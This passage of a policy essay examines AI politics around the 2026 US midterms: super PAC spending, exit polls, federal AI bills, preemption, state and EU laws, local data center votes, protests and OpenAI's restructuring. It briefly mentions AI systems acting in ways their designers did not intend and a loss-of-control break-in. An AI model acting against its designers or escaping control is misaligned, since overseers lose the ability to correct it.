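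Leading the Future's 85 percent success rate, compared with Public First's 59 percent, mostly reflects which races the network chose. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) describes how cryptocurrency committees raise their win rates by giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win anyway. Fairshake, the largest, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI committees were even more cautious in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) analyzed federal records and found that five days before the vote, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

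When Leading the Future did take a risk, its candidates usually lost. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in one of the safest Republican states in the country. Republicans in Montana and North Carolina, each backed by more than $500,000 from the network, also lost.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

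The networks' biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim that it had punished a regulator, but the nominee also wanted safety rules. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and still lost, so neither side can treat the race as proof that its money decides elections.

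A super PAC may care more about the other legislators who are watching. If a member of Congress expects an $8 million campaign against anyone who writes an AI law, supporting one becomes riskier even when nobody spends money in that member's district. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. That kind of threat works only if the money looks dangerous, and it looked less dangerous after November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future's win in New York also hurt it, because the race mobilized its opponents and prompted the staff protest that cost it half of Greg Brockman's planned donation.

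The advertisements said little about AI. Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One, from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, praised Ben McAdams of Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another promoted a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior". Fortune (2026) found the same approach in the March Illinois primaries, where AI and crypto ads only occasionally alluded to the industries paying for them. Voters who chose these candidates had not endorsed light regulation of AI, and may not have known it was at issue.

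The donors have a commitment problem of their own, because they pay before the candidate votes on anything. Leading the Future helped Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, win his race, but he came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders oppose. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after he won. The network can punish them only at a later election. It finished the 2026 campaign with just over $20 million and says it will keep spending in 2028.

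### How much of the result was about AI?

The most quoted evidence that AI mattered to voters is NBC's exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23 percent of voters called AI "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called it a "major" factor. Two-thirds of those polled expected AI to do society more harm than good.

Other accounts of the poll, such as The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, report that the 56 percent covers "AI and data centers" together. Someone worried about electricity bills and someone worried about human extinction would therefore have given the same answer, though they want different laws. Voters could also call more than one issue major, and Nazzaro and Frazin list the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy as bigger concerns.

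An issue can be a major factor in someone's vote without changing it. A committed Democrat, for example, could honestly call AI a major reason for voting Democratic. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans in its exit poll opposed a new data center in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* uses an August survey of 1,000 American adults to try to separate the issue from party loyalty. Sixty-five percent opposed data centers in their communities. Of these opponents, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. Opponents remained more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This is better evidence than the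 exit polls, but it is still a correlation in voters' plans three months before the election. Some people may have turned against data centers because candidates they already liked were campaigning against them. Neither the survey nor the exit polls estimate how many votes the issue moved.

Most of the result also has a simpler explanation. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Spending records fit a swing against one party. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculates that the main super PAC supporting Senate Republicans put 3 percent of its $345 million in outside spending behind winners, while its Democratic counterpart put all of its $281 million behind them. Groups with no particular interest in AI that had backed Republicans in close races did just as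 badly as Leading the Future.

If voters had been choosing mainly on AI policy, Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. But most Republicans backed by either network lost, Stan writes, citing Fortune's tally of the closest races. This is a crude test because the candidates' ads seldom mentioned AI, and because Public First had some wins, such as Manny Rutinel's in a competitive Colorado district. Still, party seems to have mattered far more than anyone's position on frontier models.

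Politicians may act on the exit poll anyway. Members of Congress can worry about defending an unpopular industry without a causal estimate, and most of the voters who gave the Democrats their majority distrust it. That gives supporters of regulation more leverage than the vote can be shown to justify.

### What the majority can do by itself

The party that controls a chamber also controls its committees, which can summon witnesses and demand documents without the president's consent. In October, Democrats on House committees asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI had acted in ways its designers did not intend, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). As a minority they could only ask, but from January they can issue subpoenas. Representative Greg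 Casar has said that AI executives should testify under oath.

This could change the effect of the White House Accord without amending its text, because a committee could subpoena the outside auditors' reports, which the companies are otherwise allowed to keep private, and release them. The companies would probably object that the reports contain trade secrets or security details, and they would be partly right. Committees also can't punish a company for what its audit reveals, except through publicity.

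Democrats have not settled who will do this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer remained leader after beating Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he wants one.

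These disputes affect who can shape or block AI legislation. A select committee usually investigates and recommends, while the standing committees write most legislation. If several standing committees share responsibility for AI, each can hold up its own part, and a company that fails to persuade one chair can try another, as companies have done with executive branch offices. A single committee would be easier for the public to follow, but it would also let an industry concentrate its lobbying.

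### Sixty votes and a veto

Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the Democrats have 56, so they need four Republicans. Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need roughly 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI, and his term, which ends in January 2029, will outlast the Congress that voters have just elected.

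Several existing bills together cover most of the founding terms. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives the details.

| Proposal | Main supporters | What it would do | Founding term |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Jay Obernolte (Republican), with 11 co-sponsors from both parties | Require incident reports and independent audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Inspection and pace |
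| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent), Rep. Casar (Democrat) | Bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a safety agency exists | Pace |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Make companies keep the ability to shut down their systems, and let the homeland security secretary order it after certain catastrophes | Control |
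| AI Agent Accountability Act | Sens. Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the operators and developers | Liability |
| National Workforce Transition Fund | Sen. Mark Warner (Democrat) | Pay for retraining and help for displaced workers | Division of gains and losses |

The FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills would give emergency powers to members of the president's cabinet. Under a president who prefers self-policing, a secretary might never use them, so Democrats could win a strong law that does little before 2029. The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured systems. Existing models have arguably done both, so the bill's reach would depend heavily on whether a model must meet all the criteria or only some.

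Some Republicans will support legislation on certain subjects. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy permitting bill that would, among other things, protect ordinary customers from the electricity costs of data centers. The vote was procedural, and the bill was bipartisan from the start. Rules on electricity prices also let Republicans respond to angry voters without telling AI developers how to train their models.

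Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that must pass every year, such as the defense bill, so that Trump would have to reject the whole package to block them. They could also use a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but it covers taxes and spending and would not fit safety rules. Trump could still veto either bill. A serious AI accident might matter more than any procedure. Ed Mills, an analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and he thought the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate".

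Democrats also had no clear consensus in early December on which ideas should go into a final bill, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Neither party's lawmakers had agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws. Such an override is probably the most valuable thing Congress could offer the industry.

### Why preemption gives both sides something to trade

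Federal law can preempt state law as a ceiling, which stops states from going further than Congress has, or as a floor, which cancels only weaker state laws. If Congress required developers to report a serious incident within 30 days and a state required it within three, the three-day deadline would still apply in that state under a floor, but under a ceiling developers would have 30 days everywhere.

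Leading the Future wants a single national rulebook that states could not make stricter. In June, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a bipartisan House proposal that would have temporarily overridden state AI laws. Since the election, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Obernolte. According to Politico's account, relayed by Lau and colleagues, her version would preempt only less stringent state laws and would add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not accepted the changes. Trahan may go ahead without him, but she would then have to win over the Republican senators the bill still needs without the support of its best-known Republican.

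After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, warned the industry's critics that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The same rule applies to the federal law his group wants. Without a federal statute, state laws stay in force. Trump's executive order against them can direct agencies to sue states, but it can't cancel a state law. In July 2025, even a Republican Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

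Deadlock in Washington therefore leaves developers to deal with the states, where their position got worse in November. Democrats took full control of six more states and now hold 30 governorships. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that aggressive lawmaking by the states was putting pressure on Congress to act. Each new state law gives the industry more reason to want a national rulebook, so Democrats can demand more in return for agreeing to one. They could, for instance, accept a federal ceiling on state rules in exchange for strong audits and penalties.

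Accepting a ceiling would be risky, because states could no longer respond if the technology changed quickly. A preemption clause that expired after three years would limit that risk, since Congress would have to vote again to keep it. Supporters of regulation might prefer to wait, but the next Congress may not be friendlier.

### What the states already require

In 2025, California passed the first American law aimed at frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies most strictly to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law also protects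 employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Anthropic endorsed the bill, and technology trade groups opposed it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, won a seat in Congress in November with help from Public First. His earlier bill would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, so the 2025 law was limited to what he would sign.

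In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Bores wrote with state senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours once the law takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in favor of the final version and asked for a federal law. The president of one of these companies was also funding a campaign against Bores.

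A 2024 amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that lead to discrimination in hiring, promotion and similar decisions. It also requires them to tell workers when they use AI for such decisions. Unions ask for similar rules.

The California and New York laws bind developers in a way that the White House Accord does not, because a state can sue over a breach and the public can read the safety plans. But each company still writes its own plan and decides how much risk to accept. California's law also counts losing control of a model as an incident only if somebody dies or is injured, so a developer might not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face as a loss of control. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company that meets the law's revenue threshold, and much less for the largest.

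Voters in these two states therefore got binding terms on inspection, though governors softened them first and they do not cover the pace of AI development. The rules also affect people in other places, because anyone can read a safety plan that a developer publishes for California.

### Publics with no vote in Washington or Beijing

About 96 percent of humanity lives outside the United States and, except for Americans abroad, could not vote there in November. China, the other main bargaining power, holds no competitive national elections. The order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed how exposed foreign users are, because their own governments had no say in it.

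Citizens of the European Union have the most developed alternative, the AI Act, which their elected Parliament wrote jointly with the member states' governments. The law applies to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can fine a violator up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, restrict a model or order it off the market.

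The act also gives anyone the right to complain to a national authority about a breach. People can demand an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly affects them, although the EU has postponed the main rules for such systems. Americans have no general equivalent of these rights in federal law.

Europeans can threaten to close a market of about 450 million people, but that threat has limits. The act excludes military and national security uses, so it does not cover the terms that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over. It has little effect on a model that a developer uses only inside its American offices. A developer can also withhold its models from Europe, as Meta did with some new ones in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. Europe's position would be stronger if its own developers were closer to the frontier, because losing an American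 model would then hurt it less.

Other countries have tried to regulate sales too. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large foreign developers to appoint a local representative, but its fines are tiny. Smaller and poorer countries can write similar laws, though a developer could leave most of their markets with little loss. In 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. Every member state can take part in the dialogue, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can bind a company or a government.

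A few small countries have much more leverage, because the chip industry depends on them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips. Both places have competitive elections and governments that can restrict exports. The Dutch government has mostly used this power to limit sales to China, at Washington's urging. It could ask for something in return, such as a right to inspect the models trained on the chips. Taiwan would find that harder, because it relies on American help to deter a Chinese attack, and few of its voters would want to risk losing that help for a seat in negotiations about AI.

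## Can protest and local refusal change the terms?

The Netherlands and Taiwan have leverage over frontier developers because the chip industry depends on them. American towns also have leverage because they control land where developers can build data centers and connect them to enough power. Local governments can usually refuse permission, and in 2026 residents of dozens of towns got their governments to do so.

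### What the local votes of November 2026 did

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them, as Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* for the election tracker Ballotpedia. Only voters in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under a thousand people, went the other way, rejecting an extra review of large projects. Ohio had about half of the measures. The 40 results vary widely in what they legally require.

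| Effect of the vote | Number |
|---|---|
| Bans all data centers | 5 |
| Bans only large ones, or allows narrow exceptions | 12 |
| Pauses development for six months | 3 |
| Requires zoning, a public vote or a financial guarantee | 5 |
| Rejects a rezoning, land use or draft deal that would have helped a project | 6 |
| Gives officials a non-binding opinion | 9 |

Only 17 of the 41 votes produced a ban, and nine are non-binding. Some headlines wrongly claimed that every state with a measure had voted for a ban.

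Residents forced most of these votes. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, counted 38 measures for the year by September, 31 of which had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions. McCauley (2026) reports in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that 425 signatures were enough in Clarksville, Arkansas, to force a referendum, set for 1 December, on up to $50 billion in bonds for one project. That vote concerns the financing, so rejecting the bonds would not forbid the data center.

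Only towns with an organized opposition held votes, so the results are weak evidence of national opinion. Polls are a better guide, and their results are similar. Six in ten adults told the Pew Research Center that they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

The most common limit applies to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts, which exempts ordinary data centers but stops the giant ones AI developers want. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, written for developers and investors, mentions critics who see no clear technical basis for that threshold. Developers may also be able to build below the limit. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been seeking sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because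 their largest ones face delays.

Most of the limits apply only to future projects. In many states, developers keep the permits they already have when the rules change, and Ohio projects with permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). But in June, voters in Monterey Park, California, passed, by 86 to 14 percent, a ban that covered at least one project almost ready for construction, CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports.

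WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that voters in Piqua, Ohio, also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a Meta data center. Urbana recalled its mayor with 73 percent of the vote. These recalls may influence more projects than the bans do, because council members in other towns can now expect to be recalled too if they approve a data center. Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores was meant to give legislators a similar fear, but it cost the network millions.

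### State pauses and the number of stalled projects

No state put a data center measure on the 2026 ballot. Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group, wanted a constitutional amendment banning sites above 25 megawatts, but it didn't collect the roughly 413,000 signatures it needed by the July deadline. The group is trying again for 2027 and had about 150,000 signatures by mid-November. WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) explains that it will probably need more than 459,000, because the requirement is 10 percent of the votes cast for governor and turnout in November was unusually high. People who came out to vote against data centers therefore added to the number of signatures needed for a statewide ban.

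In the first quarter of 2026, lawmakers in 14 states also proposed statewide moratoria on data centers, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting a ban, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. New York's governor later imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centers. Oregon paused certain permits.

Texas is the most surprising case because it had courted the industry. By August, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit of data center projects. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes the city council of Jefferson, Texas, unanimously passing a resolution against data centers soon afterwards. In November, Abbott lost his seat to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wants an immediate moratorium. A pause on grid connections is weaker than a moratorium because developers that generate their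 own power can still build.

Many places are now pausing data centers before anyone proposes one there. Independence County, Arkansas, had received no applications when it adopted a moratorium that runs through 2031. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year pause after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, across the state line in Minnesota. The pause applies only within Superior, so the city still has no vote on the Hermantown project.

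The best running count of stalled projects comes from Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI security company 10a Labs. The count relies on public documents such as news reports, court filings and social media, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). 10a Labs also advises AI companies on risk, though it says no client pays for the project.

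| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Combined value |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| March to June 2025 | 17 | $98 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The last row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion*, the total for all of 2025 was roughly $156 billion.

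These totals overstate what opponents have stopped. They combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, and in the first two periods slightly more than half were only delayed. They also count the full value of a project that may resume in six months or move to the next county. Data Center Watch itself warned in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since projects also stall over power supply, regulation and money. The number of disputes would have risen anyway, because companies proposed far more data centers.

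Tom's Hardware gives a much lower estimate in its election report, which says more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments totaling 2.3 gigawatts. That would be about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts the industry expects to bring online by 2027. The two counts are hard to reconcile, though the first would include projects rejected by councils or held up by lawsuits, and the second might not. Whichever count is right, the big companies had not cut their total spending. Tom's Hardware put their planned investment for 2026 at $745 billion.

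### What the Ratepayer Protection Pledge delivered

The clearest concession so far concerns electricity bills. In November 2025, Georgia voters elected two Democrats to the commission that regulates the state's power company, the party's first such statewide wins in nearly two decades. One of them, Peter Hubbard, told WIRED (republished by Mother Jones) that affordability was his voters' first concern and data centers a very close second. The number of opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026).

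On 4 March 2026, executives from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Amazon's cloud business signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to pay the full cost of the energy infrastructure for their data centers, including new power plants, and to add spare capacity to the public grid where possible. Trump told people who feared higher prices, "That's not going to happen." Techstrong IT described the event as an attempt to defuse anger over energy bills, and quoted an analyst who thought it solved a political problem before the midterms.

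The pledge is voluntary, like the White House Accord that followed in September. It gives regulators no new powers and households no claim against a company that breaks it, and there is no public record of anyone enforcing it. Customers would struggle to detect a breach, because a bill does not show which power line or plant raised it.

States and utilities set the rules that can make companies pay. Virginia eventually required the largest data center operators to cover transmission lines built only for them, and other places are adopting similar mandates, Tom's Hardware reports. Meta signed a contract for 7 gigawatts in Louisiana, and the utility, Entergy, forecasts that Meta's payments will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. The contract is enforceable, but only by Meta and Entergy.

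Congress is still working on legislation to cover what the executives promised in March, which suggests that the sponsors don't trust the pledge. The energy permitting bill that the Senate advanced in November covers part of that promise. Crowell & Moring also list the No Harm Data Centers Act, a House bill from April that would force data centers to pay for all the energy and infrastructure they use.

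The pledge probably helped establish the principle that AI companies should pay for their own power, which makes it harder for them to oppose a law requiring it. But it did not calm voters, who backed limits in 40 of 41 contests eight months later. After those votes, an industry group called Infrastructure for America responded with another voluntary pledge, this time on transparency, community investment and strain on local power and water.

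Some data center companies avoid the grid by burning gas on site, which spares other customers higher bills but pollutes the air nearby. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data center was criticized for 59 gas turbines that, according to Tom's Hardware, had no permits and sent thousands of tons of pollutants into mostly Black communities in Mississippi. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national movement against data centers to Black-led groups in nearby Memphis that had fought an earlier Musk site. Those groups wanted a say in whether such plants get built at all, which is a larger demand than a refund on electric bills.

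### Who controls the machines, and where they stand

None of the 41 measures dealt with what the computers would do. A town council has power over land, noise, water and tax breaks, so those are the things it can bargain for. Perry, Ohio, for example, now requires companies that want tax incentives to post a bond backing their promises on jobs and revenue. That is a sensible term, and better enforced than anything in the White House Accord, but it does not help settle who controls the models.

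Even on price, refusal works only if many places refuse. In the bargaining example from the start, the regions that closed their sites got none of the 15 that their refusal was worth, and all of it went to the public that was still willing to deal. As bans spread, each place still open to building can ask for more, which gives a poor county more reason to say yes. Places that refuse also give up investment. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation puts past and planned data center investment in the state at $40 billion through 2030. That figure comes from a business lobby, but a town with few employers may find it persuasive.

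Refusal can also help the companies that built first. National Law Review notes that when building gets harder, operating data centers face less new competition and may charge higher rents. A developer that already owns several large sites would lose less from widespread bans than a newcomer, so the bans could leave fewer companies in control of compute.

If enough places refused data centers, AI development could slow, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of power. Smaller sites can serve users but are less suited to training the largest models. Developers would then look abroad. In May 2025, for instance, OpenAI and its partners announced a huge campus in Abu Dhabi, where residents have no competitive national election or ballot measure they could use to stop it. The United States would keep some control through chip export licenses, but the people who had refused the data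 center would have even less say over it than before. The host country would gain leverage because it could seize the machines.

Opponents of local data centers can also influence AI development through the politicians they elect. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after building his campaign around opposition to local data centers, and he has called for a pause on AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's senator-elect, criticized data centers and wants to ban superintelligence. But the local movement is divided over whether to oppose AI itself. Angela Huffman, who helped organize the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she does not oppose AI in general, while an organizer of Conserve Ohio wants no new data center construction anywhere in the world. A law that made data centers quiet, clean and cheap for their neighbors would satisfy Huffman and probably split the coalition.

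### Protests against frontier AI itself

Several groups do object to the models. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty that would halt training of the most powerful systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Stop AI, based in San Francisco, wants a permanent ban on AGI. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and been jailed for it.

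Street protests against AI companies have been small. In June 2025, about 60 people joined a PauseAI demonstration outside Google DeepMind in London, accusing Google of failing to publish safety information for a new model on time. About 60 British parliamentarians later signed a PauseAI letter with the same complaint, which suggests that a small protest with a precise grievance can reach legislators. Google said it was keeping its commitments. In February 2026, a few hundred people marched past AI companies' London offices, in what journalists described as one of the largest protests of its kind.

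In September 2025, hunger strikers sat outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those in London asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to promise to stop releasing more powerful models if the other major developers did the same. In an interview at Davos the following January, he said he thought he would support a pause if everyone joined it. This was close to what the strikers had wanted, but it committed him to very little because no one expected every company and country to agree. A conditional promise is useful only if somebody can check whether the condition has been met.

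The largest public appeal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Its first signatories included Prince Harry, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. More than 100,000 people have since signed. An accompanying poll of American adults found that only 5 percent favored fast, unregulated development.

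Requiring public buy-in would give publics a part in deciding when the rule may change, which none of the 2026 agreements does. But the statement doesn't specify whose public counts, how to measure its consent or who would enforce the ban in the meantime. It is therefore a demand to open the question for debate, and a legislature would have to write the terms.

No developer stopped work because of the statement. The institute's earlier letter, from March 2023, asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company that year. By September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had put a similar prohibition before Congress, though the summer's break-ins make it hard to tell how much the statement contributed.

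### Why 12 million people may be the wrong target

These numbers are far below Chenoweth's 3.5 percent, which would be about 12 million Americans. The Statement on Superintelligence has about 1 percent as many signatures, and many of the signers are not American. The local movement is much bigger. Opponents held 142 protests in 42 states over one July weekend in 2026, but each would have needed about 85,000 people to reach a total of 12 million. Even the "No Kings" marches against Trump in October 2025, among the largest demonstrations in American history, drew about 7 million by the organizers' own estimate.

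The figure was never measured on campaigns for a particular law, and AI protests also differ from its cases in how much the target depends on the people protesting. A dictator falls when officials, soldiers and workers stop obeying, and a large crowd is partly a sign that they might. An AI developer needs little from most of the people who could march against it, because they do not work there and it can lose many of them as customers while investors keep paying for new data centers.

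The public can also easily see whether a dictator has left, but a developer could break a pause on frontier training unnoticed inside a data center. A movement would therefore have to stay organized long after its biggest march to make sure the pause held. And 12 million Americans protesting would put no direct pressure on developers in China.

The local votes suggest that the number of people needed depends on what the law lets them do. Clarksville's 425 signatures could hold up a multibillion-dollar financing plan because Arkansas law allowed a referendum. The few hundred people who marched in London had no such right over the companies whose offices they passed. Campaigners against frontier AI might therefore get further by finding officials who already have legal power over a developer, as opponents of OpenAI's restructuring did, than by organizing large marches.

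### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's plan

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later created a for-profit company under the charity's control, with caps on what investors could earn. In December 2024, it proposed that the for-profit company become a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The charity would receive shares and give up control.

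State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so it needed both states' attorneys general not to object. SoftBank, its largest new investor, could cut its investment by billions of dollars if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025. A court fight with either state could have delayed it past that deadline, so the officials could make OpenAI's fallback much worse just by objecting.

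In the spring of 2025, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labor groups petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets and ensure that their full value went to a truly independent nonprofit. Separately, former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates asked both attorneys general to block the plan and keep the nonprofit in charge.

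In May 2025, OpenAI said that its nonprofit would stay in control, and credited talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October, the two attorneys general, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, let a revised restructuring plan go ahead.

| Issue | What the critics wanted | What they got in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit stays in charge | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but nearly the same people sit on both boards |
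| Money | Full value for the charity, in independent hands | A stake of about 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion, held by OpenAI's own foundation |
| Investors' profits | Keep the caps | The caps are gone |
| Safety | Legal duties to the mission come before profit | On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission, and a nonprofit committee can halt a release |
| Oversight | Continuing supervision by the states | Advance notice of major changes, and a promise to stay in California |

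The critics changed the plan on its most important point by preserving the nonprofit's control of the company, but that control is weaker than it sounds because a board can hardly check a company that its own members run. The settlement requires the nonprofit to have, within a year, at least two directors who are not on the company's board, including the chair of the safety committee. The coalition largely lost on independence, and OpenAI got what its investors needed, ordinary shares without a limit on profit.

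It is uncertain how much of this the critics caused. Both attorneys general had been looking into the plan before the petitions arrived, and Musk was suing to stop it. Still, the petitions gave the officials legal arguments and political cover, and OpenAI took its opponents seriously enough to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticized it, as part of its defense against Musk. Some of the nonprofits called this intimidation.

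The result is firmer than a voluntary pledge because both states can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. But they had the most leverage before the deal closed, when OpenAI needed something from them by a certain date. The method is also hard to repeat with other developers, because Google and Meta were never charities and no attorney general had comparable power over how they are controlled.

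## Would the terms harden, or could they be reopened?

On 28 October 2025, the day its restructuring went ahead, OpenAI also announced a new contract with Microsoft that covered, among other things, what would happen once OpenAI built AGI. Six months later, the two companies changed the contract again, and no outsider could hold them to the AGI clause.

Terms harden when law, habit, vested interest or technical enforcement makes them hard or impossible to change. Renegotiation reopens agreed terms, either because a signatory wants better ones or because outsiders force the parties to reconsider. Whether terms harden or are reopened depends largely on how the parties' alternatives to the agreement change after they sign.

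### Why a party reopens a deal

Suppose an agreement between a government and a frontier developer is worth 100 a year to them together. The developer could get 50 a year by walking away, so it accepts 60, and the government gets 40. A few years later, better models and new customers mean the developer could get 80 a year by walking away. The developer then reopens the deal unless leaving would cost it more than 20 a year, for example in lost licenses or customers who no longer trust it. If the agreement has ten years left, a one-off fine would have to exceed 200 to have the same effect.

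The government can foresee this when it signs. Suppose it could take over the developer now, while it still has the power to. The takeover would wreck part of the project, leaving the government with 36 a year, or 360 over ten years, and the developer with 28 a year. If the government instead signs and the developer reopens the deal after a year, the government can hope for at most the full 100 in the first year and 20 in each of the other nine, or 280 in all. It therefore does better by taking over, although this destroys 36 of the 100 each year. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) used this logic to explain why countries sometimes fight when both would do better with a settlement.

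Now suppose leaving would cost the developer slightly more than 20 a year. It stays, so the government gets 400 over the ten years and has no reason to take over. The developer gets 600 instead of 280. A developer that expects to grow stronger can therefore gain from terms it can't easily escape.

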